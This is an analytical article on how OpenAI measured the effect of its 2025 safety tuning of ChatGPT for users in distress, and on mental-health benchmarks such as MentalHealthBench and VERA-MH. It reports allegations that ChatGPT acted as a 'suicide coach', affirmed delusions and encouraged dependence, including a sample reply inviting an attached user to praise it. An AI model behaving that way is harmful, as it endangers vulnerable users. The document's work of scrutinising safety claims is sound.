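# Does safety training for users in distress change how a chatbot behaves? Evidence from benchmarks and real traffic

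## What is distress-specific tuning, and what would show that it worked?

Distress-specific tuning is further training of a chatbot's language model to change how it responds to people who are suicidal, harm themselves, show signs of severe mental illness such as psychosis or mania, or have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI released such an update to ChatGPT in October 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company claimed that responses falling short of its own standard had become 65 to 80% less frequent. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the percentage means little unless we know which conversations it covers, which earlier model it compares with, and who graded the responses.

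The work began before the October update. OpenAI dates its training against giving self-harm instructions to early 2023. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, it said it was speaking publicly about the subject because of recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that spring, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI, though a family had brought a similar one against Character.AI, another chatbot company, the previous autumn. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death, and in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) it objected that the complaint quoted selected parts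 of his chats. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped twelve suits into one proceeding in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen further complaints from two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. These complaints are allegations, and the February order is procedural and contains no finding that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

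### How the training works

A chat model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Pretraining doesn't set a policy for replying to a person in crisis, so developers add one afterwards, in post-training. In one common technique, people write good responses to sample prompts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable. In another, the model produces several responses to the same prompt, a human or automated grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable.

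Distress-specific tuning applies these post-training methods to conversations with users who may be in distress. OpenAI's August post gives an example of the behaviour it was meant to change. A user enthusiastically says that after two nights without sleep they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A model with ordinary post-training may treat this as play and ask curious questions, which could reinforce the belief. OpenAI wanted the model to explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. A rule against giving self-harm instructions would not produce that response, because the user has not asked for any.

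OpenAI describes its process in five steps. Staff map the types of potential harm, then begin to measure them with tests, data from real conversations and user research. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions. The company then tries to reduce the harm by post-training the model and changing the product around it. Finally, it measures again and revises what did not work.

These steps rely on the taxonomy, a written guide to types of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses in each. If a user prefers the chatbot's company to that of real people, for instance, the desired response is friendly and encourages human contact. More than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 contributed to the October work. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, some rated different models' responses, and some advised on the approach more generally.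 OpenAI did not disclose how many ideal responses the clinicians wrote or what technique it used to train on them.

OpenAI uses the same taxonomy to train the model and to measure the result, so a higher score shows that the model has moved towards OpenAI's idea of a good response. Whether that idea is right needs separate evidence. The fourth step also changes the model and the product together, which makes it harder to attribute a later improvement to the training.

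OpenAI has made the last step, repeated measurement, routine. When it released GPT-5.1, a successor to the model it had updated in October, it reported that its standard pre-release checks now included tests for delusions, psychosis and mania, and for unhealthy emotional dependence.

### Three things that might change

A claim that a chatbot got safer can be about the model's responses, the behaviour of the whole product, or what happens to the people who use it. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

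The model's responses are the easiest to study. A tester gives the old and new versions the same inputs and compares their responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement to the October announcement, does this with the versions of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August and 3 October. Since the inputs are identical, a large and repeatable difference in the responses must come from the model or from any settings the tester changed along with it. The older version already had years of safety training behind it, so the comparison measures what the latest round added.

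ChatGPT has other safeguards besides the model itself. Classifiers, which are automated detectors, block some responses before the user sees them, and ChatGPT also provides links to crisis lines and reminders to take a break. It can route a sensitive conversation to a different model. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) described an alert system the same month. An adult user names a friend or relative, who receives a brief notification if automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm and trained reviewers agree. Such an alert could matter a good deal to someone in danger without changing the model's replies.

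These layers can also fail on their own. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports on an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The evaluation, led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, found that crisis alerts appeared inconsistently in test cases where the user described a specific plan for self-harm. A test of the model's text alone would not have caught this. Conversely, an outside researcher who reaches the model through the API, the interface for software developers, may record a bad response that a filter in the consumer app would have stopped.

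Distress-specific tuning is meant to improve what happens to users, which is the hardest of the three to observe. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her family gave the broadcaster nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT's reply included advice to seek professional help and the number of 988, the American crisis line. Nobody knows whether she contacted it. A grader checking that single reply against a list of required elements might well have passed it. Her mother believes that confiding in the chatbot kept Sophie from telling her friend, her therapist or her parents. If she is right, part of the harm came from months of use and would not show up in a grade for any one response. We cannot tell from the conversations whether she is right, because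 they do not show what Sophie would have done without the chatbot.

In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This is the defendant's own count, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show what ChatGPT's other responses contained or what effect any of the responses had.

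To show that the tuning affected users, a researcher would have to find out what people did after their conversations and compare them with similar people who had talked to the older version. The figures in OpenAI's October post instead measure how often signs of distress appear and how well the responses comply with the taxonomy.

### Reading a percentage

An undesired response is one that does not fully comply with the taxonomy or rubric in use, and the failure rate is the share of responses that are undesired. "65% fewer undesired responses" is a relative reduction, meaning that the failure rate fell by 65% of its earlier value. The claim has a definite meaning only when the population, comparator, grader and unit are specified.

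The population is the set of conversations used to compute the rate. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". A sample of mostly short chats could therefore show a low failure rate even if the safeguards often failed in long ones.

The October post compares the new model with two earlier ones. The reductions in real traffic are relative to the August version of GPT-5, while the reductions clinicians found are relative to GPT-4o, an older model. The two sets of percentages therefore don't measure the same improvement.

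The grader may be a clinician or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses against a rubric. The rubric's strictness matters as much as who applies it. If a reply must meet every requirement to pass, a kind and sensible reply that misses one can fail, just as a reply that affirms a delusion can.

The unit is the thing counted: a message, a conversation or a user. The choice of unit can change the answer considerably. Suppose that an update lowers the failure rate per response from 10% to 4%, that a conversation contains 20 responses, and that each response fails independently. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance that a conversation contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. The table applies this formula to that update and to one that lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.4%.

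| Failure rate per response | Relative reduction, by response | Failures avoided per 1,000 responses | Conversations with at least one failure | Relative reduction, by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 4% | 60% | 60 | 87.8% → 55.8% | 36% |
| 1% → 0.4% | 60% | 6 | 18.2% → 7.7% | 58% |

Both updates reduce failures by 60% when counted by response, but the one that started from a 10% failure rate prevents ten times as many failures per 1,000 responses as the other. It also leaves ten times as many, 40 per 1,000 compared with 4. Counted by conversation, its reduction is only 36%, because even a 4% failure rate usually produces at least one failure over 20 responses. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the exact figures would differ, but the percentage reduction would still depend on whether failures are counted by response or by conversation.

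A low failure rate can still affect many people. NPR combined OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with a count of 900 million users, and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week. If each of them received just one response that mattered, a failure rate of 1% would mean 13,500 failures a week, and 0.4% would mean 5,400. (These failure rates are invented for the arithmetic. They are not estimates of ChatGPT's.)

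Announcements often give only the relative figure. In its May 2026 post, OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no starting rate. If this means that the share of safe responses grew by half, it could have risen from 40% to 60%, cutting failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, cutting them by three quarters. It might also mean a gain of 50 percentage points. Either way, at least a third of the responses in that deliberately difficult test were failures before the update.

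### Tests and traffic

Figures like these come from two kinds of measurement. The first, offline evaluation, tests a model on a fixed or simulated set of conversations, outside real use. Its advantage is that the tester can give both versions of a model the same rare and difficult cases, in numbers large enough to reveal a difference.

Production traffic is the conversations that users have with the deployed product. A sample of it is realistic because it contains what people write, in its natural proportions, and the responses they received with the routing and filters in place.

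OpenAI used both for the October update. It chose difficult cases for the offline tests, and warned in the addendum that the error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic".

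## What did OpenAI's October 2025 update report?

OpenAI put the updated model into ChatGPT on 3 October 2025 and published its measurements on 27 October. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed on 14 October that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Nobody outside the company could check that claim against any figures until the measurements came out nearly two weeks later.

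OpenAI's October 2025 update gave figures for three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about self-harm or suicide, and those showing emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI evaluated the new model in three ways for each kind. Automated graders scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The company estimated how much the rate of undesired responses had fallen in production traffic. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated responses from the new model and an older one.

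OpenAI stated the test results as compliance rates and the other two as relative reductions, so readers can't compare them directly. Subtracting a compliance rate from 100% gives the failure rate. For psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%. That is a relative reduction of (73 − 8) / 73, or 89%.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
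|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test: compliance, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Automated test: failure rate | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
| Automated test: relative reduction | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Production traffic: relative reduction from August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians: relative reduction from GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |

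The claim in the subtitle of OpenAI's post, a reduction of 65 to 80%, matches the traffic row. (Compliance on psychosis and mania also rose by 65 percentage points, from 27% to 92%. That is a coincidence, and has nothing to do with the 65% in traffic.)

In two of the three categories, the failure rate fell by more in the test than in traffic. On psychosis and mania, it fell by 89% in the test and 65% in traffic, leaving 11% and 35% of the original rate. On emotional reliance, 6% was left in the test and about 20% in traffic. The gap looks larger when measured by these remaining failures, because in both categories the share left in traffic was more than three times the share left in the test.

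For self-harm, unlike the other two categories, the reduction was smaller in the test (61%) than in traffic (65%), but this difference is too small to interpret. If the test had exactly 1,000 conversations and we treat the two models' results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 61% reduction is about 51% to 69%. The same calculation gives 86% to 91% for psychosis and mania and 91% to 96% for emotional reliance, and neither range includes the corresponding traffic figure. OpenAI did not publish the margins of error for its traffic estimates, so the real gaps could be smaller or larger than they appear.

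OpenAI also worded the three traffic claims differently. It credited the 65% reduction for psychosis and mania to "the latest update to GPT-5" and limited that claim to challenging conversations. It also credited the update with the reduction for emotional reliance. For self-harm and suicide, it said the rate had fallen as it "rolled out additional safeguards and the improved model". That figure therefore combines the effects of the safeguards and the model, and the post contains no estimate of how much each contributed.

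### The clinicians used a different baseline

The test and traffic figures cover only the seven weeks of changes between the August and October versions of GPT-5, while the clinicians' figures start from GPT-4o, a previous-generation model. OpenAI wrote that the clinicians' feedback "echoes the quantitative improvements" in production traffic. Both show reductions, but the sizes of those reductions aren't comparable.

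Putting the figures on the same baseline requires knowing how the August GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o, and the available evidence conflicts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave both models prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. According to Futurism, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 of 120 responses and GPT-4o in 52 of 120. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the newer model was safer. By contrast, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used OpenAI's own material to estimate that the share of ChatGPT's responses that were undesired in suicide and self-harm conversations fell from about 60% before August 2025 to about 20% in August and September.

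If the October update cut failures by 65% from the August level, the reduction from GPT-4o would depend on how often the August model and GPT-4o each failed. If the August model failed 63 times in 120 and GPT-4o failed 52 times in 120, the reduction from GPT-4o would be 58%. If the August model failed 20% of the time and GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, it would be 88%. We can't tell from OpenAI's post whether the reduction from GPT-4o was smaller or larger than the reduction from the August model.

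The model that scored 27% was an earlier version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, but secondary accounts could easily lead a reader to conclude that it was GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the rise from 27% to 92% without saying which model had scored 27%, and mentioned GPT-4o three sentences later as the baseline for the clinicians' ratings. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review article, describes the whole release as a comparison of "ChatGPT 4.0 and ChatGPT 5.0".

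The clinicians' samples also make the reported reductions uncertain. The three values of n add up to 1,814, which fits OpenAI's statement that the experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so n appears to count responses from both models. If half of the 677 responses on psychosis and mania came from each model, and clinicians judged 40% of GPT-4o's undesired, the 95% interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. If they judged only 10% of GPT-4o's undesired, the interval would run from a 64% reduction to a slight increase in undesired responses. The 40% rate is more plausible because the conversations were difficult.

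### The Production Benchmarks

The addendum that OpenAI published the same day has a second set of scores, from the company's Production Benchmarks. Despite their name, these are offline evaluations on deliberately hard cases. Each score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of responses in which an LLM judge found no content that OpenAI's policies disallow.

In the addendum, the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. Truncated to whole percentages, these scores exactly match the automated results in the post (27%, 92%, 50% and 97%), which suggests that OpenAI reported the same tests twice. If so, it described them differently. The post presents the scores as compliance with desired behaviour, which sounds like a standard for a good response, while the addendum presents them only as avoidance of disallowed content. A bland,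 unhelpful response could meet the addendum's standard.

The addendum and the post use different measurements for self-harm. In the addendum, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for self-harm instructions. Neither matches the 77% and 91% in the post. The addendum's failure rate on intent fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a reduction of about 47%, compared with reductions of 61% in the post's test and 65% in traffic. OpenAI did not explain how the two self-harm tests differ.

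An asterisk marks the August scores for mental health and emotional reliance, because OpenAI created those tests after launching the August model and ran them on it later. The self-harm tests already existed. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which partly explains the low August scores and therefore the size of the improvement. A score of 0.273 doesn't mean that the August model mishandled nearly three quarters of the conversations in which real users showed signs of delusion or mania.

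The 47% reduction in failures on self-harm intent is within the range of reductions in categories that the post doesn't present as targets of this work. Failures fell by 58% on exploitative sexual content, 56% on sexual content involving minors and about 26% on personal data. The reductions of 90% on mental health and 95% on emotional reliance are much larger, and are better evidence that OpenAI changed something specific to those conversations. The score for extremism worsened slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925, and the rate of false answers on a separate test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

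Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) again reported scores for the same August and October models, and several scores had changed.

| Production Benchmarks category | Scores published 27 October | Relative reduction in failures | Scores published 12 November | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 → 0.926 | 90% | 0.251 → 0.944 | 93% |
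| Emotional reliance | 0.507 → 0.976 | 95% | 0.688 → 0.986 | 96% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 → 0.933 | 47% | 0.893 → 0.893 | 0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 → 0.890 | 44% | 0.858 → 0.943 | 60% |

Between the two publications, the August model's failure rate on emotional reliance dropped from 49% to 31%, although it was supposedly the same model. The improvement on self-harm intent disappeared. On self-harm instructions, the score rose by 8.5 percentage points in both publications, but the relative reduction in failures went from 44% to 60% because the August model's starting score was higher in the second.

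OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests "may evolve over time", and a change in the conversations or the grader would explain these shifts. In November it didn't give a reason for them or publish the number of conversations in each category, so we can't rule out chance for the smaller ones. The reductions for mental health and emotional reliance were still very large after the shifts. The result for self-harm intent did not hold, so I would put little weight on the 47%.

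### What OpenAI left out

The most important missing figure is the failure rate in production traffic. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 60% to 21% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also did not report how many real responses it graded, the dates covered, or confidence intervals for its estimates. It acknowledged that its detector misses some sensitive conversations and wrongly flags others, but did not say how often.

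In the November addendum, OpenAI partly acknowledged that its results were imprecise. It had compared GPT-5.1 with its predecessor in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time. The results had "wide error bars", OpenAI wrote, because undesired responses in sensitive situations are extremely rare and the tests were fairly small. OpenAI described most of the differences in words, such as a "slight" improvement with low statistical confidence, and again published no rates. It is also unclear whether "extremely rare" means rare among all of ChatGPT's responses or among those in sensitive conversations. Undesired responses could be rare overall because few conversations are sensitive, yet still be common within those few.

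Without the missing figures, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many users still receive undesired responses. Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of* (2025) put the number of people whose conversations may indicate suicidal planning or intent at about 1.2 million a week, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that October. We can't multiply that number by a failure rate, because the published figures set only a very loose limit on the rate. The earlier rate can't have exceeded 100%, so after a 65% reduction the new one is at most 35% and could be close to zero.

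Even with an exact rate per response, we could not work out how many people received undesired responses. Suppose each of the 1.2 million users receives ten relevant responses in a week, and 1% of those 12 million responses are undesired. The 120,000 undesired responses could go to 120,000 people, if each receives one, or to 12,000, if each receives ten. To estimate the number of people, we would need to know how the undesired responses were spread across users, whether OpenAI graded the same kind of conversation that it counted for the prevalence estimate, and how many people in danger its detector missed.

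Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations had undesired responses, but they had to make many assumptions. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who are in the United States, and scaled the result up to cover other companies' chatbots. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week and applied their estimated shares of undesired responses: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose even though the estimated rate fell, because the number of relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million.

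The totals are probably much too high. The 20% and 8% are close to the failure rates in OpenAI's automated self-harm test, which uses difficult cases that do not represent average traffic. Mengesha and colleagues also set out to count conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them, whereas OpenAI counts any response that does not fully comply with its taxonomy. A sympathetic response that discourages suicide but omits another required element would fail only OpenAI's standard.

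The paper's conclusion about the trend is less sensitive to these problems. If the true failure rates were a tenth of its estimates in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the proportional increase would be the same. The falling rate comes directly from OpenAI's figures, however, so it doesn't independently confirm that ChatGPT improved. After allowing for uncertainty, the paper assigns a weight of only 58.6% to the finding that use grew while harm per conversation fell. It also criticizes OpenAI's reporting as "graphical or relative, rather than absolute".

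### Criticism and OpenAI's response

Robin Feldman of the AI Law & Innovation Institute credited OpenAI with transparency and with trying to improve, in comments to the BBC reported in Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent*. Wired noted that no robust data on how often such conversations occur had been available before the disclosure.

Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and left the company in 2024. In a New York Times essay, quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, he called the disclosure a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had published it "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He told the company, "Prove it." In an edited version of the essay, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he proposes regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit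 already publish other safety data this way.

Adler is right that OpenAI gave no earlier prevalence figures, though it did compare the rate of undesired responses with August's. If the share of users showing suicidal intent fell from one quarter to the next, the chatbot might have helped them, they might have stopped using it, or OpenAI might have changed its detector. Quarterly rates of undesired responses in real traffic, measured the same way each time, would be more useful for judging the training. OpenAI warned in October that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, which would make trends in either measure less reliable.

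Adler had also argued, more broadly, that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, and Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, set this point beside the claim of a 65 to 80% reduction. This doesn't show that any of OpenAI's figures is wrong, but we should ask which results the company measured and chose not to publish. The missing traffic rates are an obvious candidate. The Production Benchmarks are also hard to check. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, complained that OpenAI had provided "vanishingly little detail" about what they test beyond the names of the categories.

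Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* took the clinicians' reductions of 39 to 52% as a sign that OpenAI "still has a ways to go". A relative reduction can't show whether that is true. The column makes a stronger objection to one of the sample responses OpenAI published to illustrate the new behaviour. A user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The chatbot encourages human contact, then ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer observed that this question invites the user, who may be too attached to the chatbot, to continue the conversation by praising it. The response may comply fully with OpenAI's taxonomy, in which case a higher compliance score would mean more responses like it.

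Wired noted that OpenAI had designed its own benchmarks, and that better ratings from doctors could not show whether people in distress would seek help sooner or behave differently. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Wired he hoped more people "might be able to be directed to professional help", and get it earlier than they otherwise would have. He told Platformer that OpenAI was in the early stages of making it easier to reach a mental health professional or an emergency contact, for example by pressing a button in the app, and that it needed to do much more work with experts to find the best approach.

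## What is in the tests run before release?

OpenAI published the scores from its October tests without the conversations that produced them, so readers could not judge how hard or realistic those conversations were. In 2026, OpenAI and several outside groups released tests that others can inspect. Most follow one of two designs. In a fixed-conversation test, the model writes only the next response to a dialogue written in advance. In a simulated-user test, a second language model plays a person in distress, and the two models reply to each other.

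### Fixed conversations

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 fixed conversations, on 23 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and did not show how models handle the full range of conversations about mental health.

The conversations are synthetic. OpenAI generated them to imitate general patterns of use, kinds of user and writing styles, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, a Spanish-language account of the technical report. The imagined users include adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. About 650 of the conversations (53.5%) involve no acute distress, 221 (18.2%) are severe and 344 (28.3%) are emergencies.

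More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria for judging a response, and a third reviewed the criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much the behaviour would help or harm the user. The criteria include whether the response asks for missing context, gets the clinical facts right, respects the user's autonomy and treats the situation as urgent when it is.

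The model being tested then responds to the conversation four separate times, because its output is partly random and one response may be good and the next bad. An LLM judge checks each response against the criteria. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

A weighted score of this kind is harder to interpret than a failure rate. Suppose the criteria for one conversation give 10 points for asking whether the user is safe, 8 for suggesting someone to contact and 6 for a sympathetic tone, and deduct 8 for agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless. A response that does all four things gets 16 points out of 24. So does a response that asks about safety and is sympathetic, but doesn't suggest anyone to contact or agree that the situation is hopeless. If the average score rises after an update, the model may be doing less harm, or it may only be doing more of the helpful things. To tell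 which, we would need to know how often responses lost points.

OpenAI also asked 44 adults from 16 countries what they thought of the conversations without acute distress. All of them had used AI for emotional or mental health support. According to the technical report, their opinions complement professional judgement but do not replace it.

According to Diario TI, the report concludes that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. OpenAI wrote the test, chose the judge and published the results, so a company is again measuring its own product. If the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, favours the style of other OpenAI models, their scores will be too high.

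### How the mix of cases affects the score

MentalHealthBench warns that its mix of topics differs from the mix in ChatGPT conversations. This matters because the average score depends on how many conversations of each type the test contains. An update that raised the score on emergencies by 30 points, and changed nothing else, would raise the average by about 8.5 points. If emergencies made up 4.5% of the test instead of 28.3%, the same update would raise the average by less than 1.5 points.

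The 4.5% comes from an older test, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about all kinds of health topics. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), it has become one of the tests developers use most to evaluate mental health responses, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported results on it. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in BMJ Mental Health, identifies 332 of the conversations as being about mental health. Of those, 89 concern postpartum depression, while only 15 involve a suicidal crisis, five an eating disorder and three psychosis.

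With 15 conversations, if the failure rate fell from 10% to 4%, the number of failures would go from one or two to one or none, which could easily be luck. If a model went from the lowest possible score to the highest on all 15, its overall HealthBench score, an average over 5,000 conversations, would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer could therefore make its model much better or much worse for suicidal users without visibly changing the score it advertises. The article recommends that developers report results separately for each domain and each type of failure.

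Counts of the mental health conversations in HealthBench differ. Clinicians working on *HealthBench-Psych* counted 610, nearly twice the 332 in the BMJ article. The article's classification may have missed some. Human reviewers agreed with 98% of its decisions to exclude a conversation (a negative predictive value of 0.980). If the other 2% were wrong across all 4,668 excluded conversations, the classification missed about 93, a third of the gap. The rest probably comes from different definitions of a mental health conversation.

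HealthBench-Psych compared 20 models on the larger subset, using three LLM judges from different companies so that no single company's model decided the ranking. The best models were statistically tied. The paper also measured how often models refused to respond, which matters for distress-specific tuning because a model can avoid harmful replies by not answering.

MentalHealthBench can better detect a change because it has 344 emergencies. If an update cut the failure rate in those conversations from 10% to 4%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2 to 10 percentage points, assuming each conversation gives one independent result for each model. But if the rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, there would be about three failures before the update and one after it, too few to tell whether anything had changed.

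### Who wrote the earlier turns

Another limitation of a fixed conversation is that the model being tested did not write the chatbot's earlier responses. OpenAI uses this deliberately in its Production Benchmarks. Its November 2025 addendum on GPT-5.1 describes the offline tests as typically "very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". For instance, an older model might have gone along with a user's delusion for many messages before the new model responds.

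Such a test measures whether the new model can recover from a bad start. Recovery is difficult because language models tend to continue in the manner of the text they are given, so it is useful to know whether training has made it more likely. But a user who talks to the new model from the beginning may never reach that point. Training the model to question a delusion in its first response could help many users and still barely improve its score on seeded conversations. A model could also learn to correct an earlier model's obvious mistakes but remain prone to drift into subtler ones of its own.

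A fixed conversation history ensures that the old and new models receive identical inputs. Using simulated users reduces that control but lets the chatbot's earlier responses affect the rest of the conversation.

### Simulated users

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Most of its developers work at Spring Health, an American mental health company. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test generates conversations, judges them and combines the ratings.

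The test begins with 100 descriptions of imaginary users, called personas. Clinicians set 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk as a control group. The developers randomly assigned other characteristics, including age, gender, financial stress, social isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and whether the person discloses them. GPT-5.2 wrote biographical details and a phrase the person might use, Grok 4 wrote a second phrase, and clinicians checked the finished list. Because 90% of the personas are at some risk, the test produces far more relevant conversations than a sample of ordinary users would.

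Another language model then plays the persona in a conversation with the chatbot. Early simulated users were unconvincing. They wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers added instructions about style and told the model to leave once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more useful to offer. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations for each persona, with a maximum of 30 turns.

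An LLM judge rates each conversation on five dimensions. These are whether the chatbot:

- detects potential risk;
- asks clarifying questions about the risk;
- guides the user to human care;
- is supportive and appropriately validating;
- reminds the user of the limitations of AI and avoids encouraging harmful behaviour.

The judge works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of which have a yes or no answer. Within each dimension, questions about the most serious failures come first. If the judge finds a failure, it rates the conversation as either "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" on that dimension and moves to the next one. A conversation gets the "Best Practice" rating only if the judge reaches the end of the questions without finding any failure. This makes it possible to see which question a chatbot failed on, although a serious failure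 may hide lesser ones that the judge never looked for. (Clinicians and LLM judges have agreed fairly well when applying the rubric to the same simulated conversations.)

The last step is to turn the ratings into percentages. Suppose a chatbot has 200 conversations and the judge marks 20 of them "Not Relevant" for guiding the user to human care. Of the other 180, it rates 126 as best practice, 36 as suboptimal and 18 as potentially very harmful. VERA-MH would report that 10% of the conversations were not relevant and that, of the rest, 70% were best practice, 20% suboptimal and 10% potentially very harmful. Repeating this for all five dimensions gives 20 numbers and no overall score. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes chatbots harder to compare, but with a single score, a chatbot could make up for failing to notice danger by having a pleasant manner.

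The percentages for two versions of a chatbot may be based on different sets of conversations. If the chatbot notices possible risk and the simulated user then denies having suicidal thoughts, guidance to human care is no longer relevant and the conversation is left out of that percentage. Distress-specific tuning might lead a model to ask about suicide more often or more tactfully, and simulated users might then admit to suicidal thoughts more often, or deny them more often. Anyone comparing the old and new versions should therefore also check whether the share of conversations left out as not relevant has changed.

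Belli and colleagues used VERA-MH to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, each the flagship of a different company. This comparison can show how the companies' models differ, but it cannot isolate the effect of training on any one of them. To measure that effect, a tester would need to run the versions of a model from before and after the training with the same personas, simulated-user model and judge. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that evaluating a single provider costs around $220, so a before-and-after comparison should be affordable.

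The models that play the user and the judge in these tests are commercial products, and their owners can change them without notice. If a developer tests the old version of its chatbot in spring and the new version in autumn, part of any difference might come from a change in the simulated user. Testing both versions at the same time would be safer.

VERA-MH generates new conversations for every run, so a developer can't easily train a model on the exact questions. But its 100 personas are public and fixed, and Belli and colleagues warn that a model could overfit to them, learning to do well with those personas in particular. Developers also build tests so that they can train against them. Pombal writes in *Inside MindEval* that his company, Sword Health, built a multi-turn benchmark while developing its own mental health models because "we could not improve what we could not measure". This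 is sensible, but once a developer has used a test to guide training, a higher score on it is weaker evidence of better behaviour elsewhere than a higher score on a test that played no part in the training.

VERA-MH tests the model through the API and scores only its text. It does not cover pop-ups, break reminders or referrals to human staff, and each conversation begins without any history from earlier ones.

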